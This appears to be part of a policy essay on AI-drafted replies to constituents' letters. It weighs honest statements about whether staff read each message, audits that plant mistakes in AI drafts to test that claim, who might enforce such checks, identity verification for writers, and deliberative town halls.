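Disclosing whether anyone read a constituent's message covers both listening and answerability, and it stays useful however the office drafts its letters. If nobody read an email, the office could write: "We counted your message as in favour of the bill, but nobody read it individually." Few offices would volunteer that, but they wouldn't have to. Once most offices that read their mail say so, constituents can take a letter that doesn't say so as a sign that nobody read their message.

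All this depends on how many of the statements are true. The nurse's confidence can be worked out if someone reads 30% of emails and every email they read gets a statement. If a tenth of the unread emails also get a false one, she should be 81% sure that someone read hers. If half of them do, she should be only 46% sure.

Nobody appears to have tested how telling constituents that a person read their message affects trust. In the experiments by Schilke and Reimann, adding that a person had reviewed the AI's output didn't prevent a loss of trust, but constituents may care more that somebody read their message than that somebody checked the reply.

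With office-wide reporting, an office doesn't have to state how it handled each letter. Every quarter, it could publish how many messages it received, how many a person read in full, how many it only counted, and what it passed to the member. A constituent would learn the odds that a person read her whole letter and whether the member saw even a summary, which she couldn't learn from a label on the reply.

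Parts of the US legislative branch already publish something similar about their software. In its report on July to September 2024, the Committee on House Administration (2024) links to public lists of AI uses at the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Smithsonian and the office of the House Clerk. The list kept by the House's Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the technology for members' offices, is internal. None of these lists covers how a member's office reads its mail. The House moved away from reporting on AI in February 2024, when the Chief Administrative Officer stopped paying for offices' ChatGPT subscriptions and so freed the offices from a duty to report on their use. The committee says the officer hoped this would increase use.

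An office could make its figures look better by defining "read" loosely or by leaving form emails out of the total. A common definition would help, such as a person having seen the full text and recorded the writer's main point. Publication would still embarrass offices that read little, so few are likely to publish first unless their legislature requires every office to report.

### When a false statement pays

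Printing "Tom Pearce read your email" takes no effort, and reading the email does. An office that cares only about cost will print false statements unless it expects to lose more from them than it saves. For each letter, honesty is the cheaper policy only if:

chance of a spot check × penalty > effort saved

Suppose an MP's office saves £3 per letter by skipping ten minutes of reading by staff paid £18 an hour. A checker examines 2% of letters and always recognises a false statement. Over 1,000 unread letters, the office would save £3,000 and the checker would find about 20 false statements, so the penalty for each would have to exceed £150 to outweigh the saving.

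If the checker recognises only half of the false statements it examines, the penalty has to exceed £300. Checking 10% of letters perfectly would lower that threshold to £30, but would require five times as many checks.

Legislatures are unlikely to fine an MP £150 over a letter, so a published finding is a more realistic penalty. It embarrasses an office only once, however many false statements the office made, so an office that saves more by making more of them must also value its reputation more to be deterred. If 2% of letters are checked, an office that makes 100 false statements saves £300 and has an 87% chance of being caught, so it has to value its reputation at more than about £346 to be deterred. At 1,000 false statements, discovery is practically certain and the figure rises to £3,000. Most MPs would presumably pay that much to avoid a headline about lying to constituents, so the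 penalty may be less of a problem than the checking.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that House staff who break the AI rules can in theory lose their jobs and even face fines or prison. But no case of formal discipline is known, and severe penalties deter little when the chance of a check is negligible.

### How to check whether somebody read a letter

Correspondence software can record that an aide opened an email and how long it stayed open, but the aide may not have read it. The office could ask aides to note each writer's main point, but an aide could use a model to write the notes.

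A check that uses test letters would be harder to fake. A checker could send an office realistic emails and arrange with the software company for the AI's draft replies to contain a mistake that only someone who had read the email would notice. The draft reply to the nurse, for instance, might wrongly sympathise about a cancelled morning bus. If the reply goes out with the mistake and a statement that Tom Pearce read the email, he probably didn't read it. The office can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know which letters are real. The test also doesn't require any outsider to see a real constituent's letter.

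Even careful readers miss mistakes, so an office shouldn't fail the test for missing just one. Suppose an office fails if it misses at least eight of ten planted mistakes. If honest readers miss 30% of them, an honest office has about a 0.2% chance of failing, while a dishonest office, where nobody reads the emails, misses them all and is certain to fail. But if honest readers miss 70%, as the doctors who reviewed faulty AI drafts roughly did, 38% of honest offices would fail. The mistakes therefore have to be obvious to anyone who has read the email, and the checker should first test them on people known to have read it.

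Test letters also take up staff time, as the academic audit studies did. If tests made up 2% of the mail, a House office that receives 1,000 messages a week would get 20 of them. Far fewer would be enough to judge an office over a year, though not to deter every false statement.

### Who could check an elected member's office

A member could check how staff use AI, as Senator Slotkin does with unannounced spot checks. She has good reason to find out whether aides are sending nonsense in her name. A member who only wanted to appear to read constituents' letters would have no such reason, and constituents wouldn't learn the results in either case.

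The Chief Administrative Officer has the technical access but works for the members. The House Communications Standards Commission is a better candidate because it already sets rules for what members send to constituents. *The House of Representatives Communications Standards Manual* (2024) bars official communications from targeting people by party affiliation. Members already accept some outside control over their letters, so a rule against false reading statements would be a modest addition. At Westminster, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards investigates complaints about MPs' conduct and could perhaps consider a false statement, but doesn't routinely check their mail.

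A university or a charity could send test letters without anyone's permission. It couldn't plant mistakes in the drafts, so it would have to rely on mistakes in the replies. It also couldn't punish anyone, but it could publish what it found, so Bovens's point about ombudsmen applies here.

Outside checks face serious objections. Voters choose representatives to exercise their own judgement, including about how their staff spend their time. An MP who reads no mail but holds three public meetings a week may be listening well, and a checker who measures only reading could push that MP's staff to spend time on mail instead of meetings. The party in control of a legislature might also use inspections to harass its opponents. Letters also contain medical and immigration details that constituents never meant an inspector to see.

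American practice already leans towards letting offices decide how to use AI. According to an article from AEI, a Washington think tank, Congress's IT departments avoid telling offices exactly how to use it because they want members to decide what they are comfortable with. The House's rules, quoted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, describe principles to guide members "if they choose to incorporate this technology".

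These objections are strong against a rule that every office must read its mail, but much weaker against checking whether an office's voluntary statement is true. The MP with three public meetings could make no claim about reading mail. To reduce the partisan risk, the checker could choose offices at random, send each the same number of tests, and publish every result. A checking body with equal numbers from each party would also help, though its members might agree not to find fault with any office.

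### Casework, policy mail and a way to reach a person

A single disclosure rule for all mail would work badly for casework. When the nurse asks for help with her missing proof of disability, she needs the name of her caseworker, the date the office contacted the agency, and the date she should expect news. She can check all of these against what happens. A label disclosing AI use adds little unless AI helped decide what to ask the agency for. In that case, a mistake could harm her, and she should know whom to ask about it.

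A status page could supply much of this. At the Committee on House Administration's hearing *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Ken Ward, who leads the House's digital service, suggested letting constituents log in to see how their cases were going. Representative Norma Torres, who has open cases that are ten years old, wanted whoever answers her phones to be able to give an update without seeing the caller's Social Security number.

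A reading statement matters for policy mail because the constituent has little other evidence that anyone read her letter. For a form email, the honest message is shorter. The office can say that it received 1,140 copies, counted hers among them, and attached a letter setting out the member's position. It then doesn't need to simulate personal attention, and the aide can spend the time on people who wrote their own letters.

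Both kinds of mail should give the nurse a way to reach a person. Lobel notes that knowing about AI gives people the chance to demand a human instead, but this helps little if no one is available. A working phone number or reply address is the easiest of these measures for constituents to check, since they can try it. It also lets them tell the office about errors in its letters. If 5% of the people who received 1,000 replies in a week asked for a person, and each needed ten minutes, an aide would spend just over eight hours on them. An office that saves less time than that by using AI would spend more time on mail than it did without AI.

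Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the hearing that staff, not chatbots, answer constituents' calls to the state. Staff use AI tools to look up information while they talk, and such practices helped cut the time it takes to answer a call from 40 minutes to three. Neblo told the same hearing that 80% of citizens found AI chatbots unacceptable for substantive matters. That overstates the opposition if the figure comes from the survey reported earlier, in which about a third of respondents were neutral or had no view.

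### What letter writers should have to show

A contact form could ask constituents whether they used AI, which seems fair if representatives have to say who read a letter, but no one could check the answer. People who honestly said yes would be at a disadvantage with any aide who discounts AI-written mail. Those most likely to need the help, such as people writing in a second language, would lose most.

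Offices have a better claim to know whether a writer exists and lives in the district than whether the writer used AI. Letters written by chatbots can still show how many people want a late bus restored, but only if the senders are real. The House's 2024 list of AI uses includes software that checks ZIP codes, but an impostor can pass the check by entering a local one.

A home address would be much harder to fake if the office posted a code to it. The writer would enter the code once, and the office would accept later messages from the same account. Each code would cost a stamp and take a few days to arrive, and many people would give up before then. Matching names with the electoral register is faster, but it excludes constituents who can't vote or haven't registered.

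Torres warned the hearing that nearly one in three working Americans has very few digital skills, and described the trouble constituents had when the Department of Veterans Affairs began to require digital IDs. An office could avoid shutting such people out by making verification optional. It could count verified and unverified messages separately in its mail report and keep reading both. Agencies already require an identity check before they will discuss a constituent's case, so the extra burden falls on people writing about policy.

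Disclosure is simpler for organised campaigns. An advocacy group that supplies the text, or a model to vary it, could tell the representative's office. The office would then know that a thousand differently worded letters came from one campaign, without guessing from their style. Groups that want their supporters to look spontaneous would hide their role, so the office would still have to watch for letters that arrive together and make the same points.

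### Town halls as another channel

If letters can no longer provide much evidence in either direction, constituents and members could move some of their exchange to places where they can see each other respond. Neblo told the hearing that in his deliberative town halls, the member's office invites a random sample of the whole constituency to an online discussion of one issue. Researchers survey the participants before the discussion and again about two weeks later, and they also survey a control group.

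Each participant joins through a personal link, which makes it hard but not impossible for outsiders to take part. The random invitations also change who turns up. At the first forums, people submitted more than 1,400 questions and comments, and the organisers didn't have to remove any as abusive, inciting or vulgar. Neblo said that every member who had held such a forum had gained in trust, approval and votes, although some gains were small. After one bipartisan forum, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell to about its level 38 years earlier. These results come from people who run the forums and want Congress to hold more of them, and the testimony doesn't show how long the drop in hostility lasted.

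A live answer is better evidence of attention than a letter, because a member who hasn't understood the nurse's question will usually show it. But a member can answer only so many questions in one session, and a forum on transit doesn't help a constituent who wrote about fishing permits. Like letter writers, participants also can't see whether what they said affects the member's vote.

Brazil lets far more people take part, but with less contact with legislators. Its Senate invites the public to send questions for committee hearings. Noveck reported 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 (about 84 per hearing) and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024 (about 157 per hearing). AI removes duplicates and groups similar questions for staff. Senators reportedly now call to complain when the list is late, which suggests that at least some use it. According to Wilson (2025), some bills in the lower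 house attract tens of thousands of comments, which AI groups into arguments for and against.

When a senator asks a constituent's question aloud, the constituent and everyone watching know that it reached someone. Most questions never get that far, and software that groups them can lose an unusual one, just as it can lose an unusual letter. Town halls and public questions can supplement letters, but a constituent with a private problem or an unpopular opinion still needs to be able to write.

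### The case against disclosure

The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that congressional staff have written speeches for members for almost as long as Congress has existed. Nobody expected those speeches to be labeled. If the member stands behind a letter, it's hard to see why constituents should be told that software wrote it but not that a staffer did.

Labels may also lower people's opinion of good work. Lobel describes an experiment in which radiologists rated the same diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI system, although people had written all of it. An office that labels an accurate, carefully checked letter can expect constituents to think less of the letter. Without enforcement, this harms only the offices that obey the rule. If AI becomes part of every email program, every letter will carry the label, and constituents will stop noticing it.

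I find this argument against authorship labels largely convincing. The strongest objection is that an aide who wrote an individual answer had to find out what the constituent had said, while no one in the office has to do so when a model writes it. But that is a reason to tell constituents whether anyone read their letter, not who wrote the reply.

The comparison with ghostwriting is a weaker objection to a reading statement. A speech doesn't answer anybody, so a speechwriter's anonymity doesn't mislead the audience about whether anyone listened to them, but a reply that mentions the nurse's shift implies that somebody took in what she wrote. The requirement also wouldn't apply only to AI users, since an office that sends stock letters to people whose emails it never opened would have just as much to explain.

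If one office admits that it reads 30% of its mail and another claims 90% without evidence, constituents will probably prefer the second. Until somebody checks such claims, a cautious office might do better to publish no figure, offer a phone number that a person answers, and keep AI away from emails so that any personal detail in a reply comes from someone who read the constituent's email.
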